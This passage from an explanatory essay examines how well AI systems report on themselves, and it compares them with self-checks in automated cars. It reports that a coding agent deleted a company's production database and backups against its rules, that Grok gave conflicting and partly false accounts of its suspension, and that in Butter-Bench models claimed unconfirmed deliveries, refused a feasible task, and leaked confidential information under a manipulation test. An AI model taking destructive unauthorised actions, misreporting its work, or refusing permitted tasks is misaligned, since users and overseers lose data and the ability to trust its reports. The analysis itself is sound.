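After a similar accident in 2026, an AI agent described itself much more accurately. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted them.

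Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this on its own, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

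When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed when it should have checked. Tom's Guide used this admission as its title, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*.

The agent could have written this confession, which reads like introspection, from the record alone. If the rules and its commands were both still in the conversation, it could compare them to see which rules it had broken and that no check came before the deletion. Another model given the same log and told that the work was its own would probably have written much the same confession. Comșa and Shanahan's point about conversations that an engineer swaps between models suggests this test, which anyone with the log could run in a few minutes.

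By saying it "guessed", the agent implied that it was unsure when it sent the command, but the log doesn't show whether it was. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma evaluates an answer as soon as the answer is complete, so Claude may have had some internal signal of doubt that didn't affect what it did. Or it may have had no such signal, and called the command a guess only because it had turned out badly.

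By its own account, the agent could have checked what the command would delete but didn't. Its later description was plausible and, as far as the log shows, probably correct, but it came too late to be useful. Crane needed the agent to say before the deletion that it didn't know what the command would remove. A confession is also a poor guide to future behaviour, because a new session normally starts without it.

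### A chatbot explains its own suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok what had happened, and its answers varied a good deal:

- It called a screenshot of the suspension a fake, as Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, reports.
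- It blamed its own statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. NDTV reproduces posts to this effect, including one that said X had flagged the content under its rules on hateful conduct.
- It mentioned technical bugs and answers that users had reported as incorrect, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).
- In another of the posts that NDTV reproduces, it said that official details were unclear.

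Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it. He had an obvious interest in playing down the political explanation, but he was probably right about Grok. Suspending an account doesn't change the model's weights or activations, so even perfect access to its own processing would not have revealed the reason. The reason could have reached Grok only through text, and RTHK found that nobody had given an official explanation, though Gizmodo reports that X had referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts".

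Outsiders therefore can't tell which explanation was right, or whether any was. Some are compatible, since X could have flagged the statement about Gaza under its hateful-conduct rules. Only the denial that there had been a suspension was plainly false. Grok lacked the information and gave plausible explanations anyway, one of which may be true by luck.

People noticed because many of them asked the same question in public and compared the replies, which amounted to unplanned repeated sampling. Someone who asked once in private would have had only one story and nothing to compare it with. If it was the story about Gaza, that person might have taken it as inside evidence of censorship, although the program had no inside information about the decision.

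Grok did give the right answer at least once, when it said the details were unclear. It could evidently admit ignorance, but whether it did seems to have depended on the wording of the question or on chance.

### An office robot with a failing charge

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that, unlike Grok and the coding agents, had a gauge for what people asked it about. Their company, Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The model chose actions such as driving, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock, and it could request the battery status. The formal trials consisted of six delivery tasks, with five attempts at each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, compared with an average of 95 per cent for three people who steered the robot with the same tools.

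Earlier, while the team was still developing the test, the charging dock malfunctioned as the battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly received the same instruction to redock, and its replies changed.

| Reply | Readings it reported | Explanation it gave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19%, not charging, docking timed out | The sensors may not see the dock, or the charge may be too low to dock |
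| Second | 19%, 14.11 volts, −0.91 amps, not charging | Something may be blocking the dock, or the dock may have no power |
| "Loop 21" | The same | Corrupted memory and total system failure |
| "Loop 23" | The same | Anxiety about separation from the charger |

By loop 25 the model was writing a musical about its situation, and even the lyrics included the correct charge. It had also claimed to have achieved consciousness, alongside a line from the computer in the film *2001*. That claim imitates fiction, and no reading in the table supports it.

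The model's first two explanations were sensible and used the information it had. It recommended that somebody check the dock's power and move the robot into a clear line of sight, and the dock did have a fault. In the published extracts, though, the only response was the same instruction to redock, from a process that could not act on the accurate report. The model's later explanations named faults that none of its readings supported.

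The constant figures are a little suspicious, because a battery discharging at 0.91 amps should run down. Either the attempts followed one another quickly or the model was copying old numbers from the conversation, and it is unclear from the published text which happened. If the model was copying, the later figures didn't reflect the battery's state at the time.

Staff found the outburst when they read the model's internal reasoning. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce it with newer models, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

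The robot's other errors concerned its body and its work. A model drove the robot down stairs until the team told it that the robot had wheels. It then avoided stairs, but as Sharrock and colleagues point out, nobody could list every physical limit of a more complicated machine. On another occasion the model tried to warn people about stairs by moving closer to photograph them, but it controlled small movements poorly and drove the robot over the edge. Llama 4 Maverick underestimated what the robot could do. It refused to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, although its instructions explained that people could put things on the tray.

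In one formal trial, Grok 4 sent a message saying it had delivered the butter, then left for the dock six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter. It had a camera and a command for waiting, so it could have checked whether the message was true. Across the six models, only 10 per cent of attempts at this task included a proper wait for confirmation. The paper gives two figures for people, 67 and 50 per cent, so they had difficulty with the task too.

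The team also made models believe, falsely, that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information from an empty desk. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the open laptop there, perhaps without recognising the document as confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but told the person where the laptop was. Showing that the threat made any difference would require a comparison with a fully charged robot. Still, the more a machine acts on what it detects about itself, the more somebody could gain by falsifying its readings.

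### Cars that must notice their own faults

Legal rules require automated cars to report on themselves. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane and return control to the driver when necessary. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

According to the text MarkLines reproduces, an active system must manage every situation, including failures. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must be able to stop the car. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off as soon as the demand begins. The rules therefore specify what must happen after the car's report, whereas the office robot's correct diagnosis of its dock had no consequences.

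GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists later amendments, in force since January 2023, that raised the top speed to 130 kilometres per hour and added requirements for collecting data. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to put down a phone and take the wheel. The car therefore has to detect a fault at least that far ahead of any danger, or be able to keep driving safely despite the fault.

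The basic tool for this is the self-check, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking, defines as a built-in function that checks for system failure semi-continuously. To build one, engineers choose something measurable, decide which values count as healthy and specify what happens outside that range. For example, they might require 30 images a second from a camera and have the car alert the driver if fewer than 25 arrive. They can then unplug the camera to see whether the car responds, which is the counterpart of concept injection. They can measure the false positive rate by running the car with everything connected.

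Nobody can test a language model's answers about itself as completely as a self-check, because people can ask it anything. The Replit agent answered questions about rollbacks, its motives and presumably hundreds of other matters in the same fluent style, whether or not it had any information on them. A self-check, however, gives no warning of anything outside its list. If every sensor works but the software mistakes a trailer for open sky, all the checks may pass. The laboratory alarms for robots have the same limitation. A dashboard without warnings therefore means only that the car has found none of the listed faults.

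Regulation No. 157 describes what an approved system must do, but it does not show how often cars on the road detect their own failures. Counting transition demands would not show this either, because a car issues no demand for a fault it misses. Investigators would have to find faults independently and then check the car's records for a warning. The rules on data collection may make that easier, but chatbot users have no similar rules to rely on.

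Fully driverless cars have no driver to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for them on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have a company-wide system for managing safety and present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules include a shared method for validating the vehicles. If a similar rule applied to coding agents, Replit would have had to show before release that its agent could correctly say whether a deletion was reversible, and one test rollback would have exposed the agent's error.

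Designers can also combine the two approaches. The office robot already had a command that returned its battery status, and the model at first reported the figures correctly. The robot's software could have sent each reading directly to the staff, with the time it was taken, and labelled anything the model added as unmeasured. The staff would then have seen that the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging, even if the model also wrote about its anxieties.
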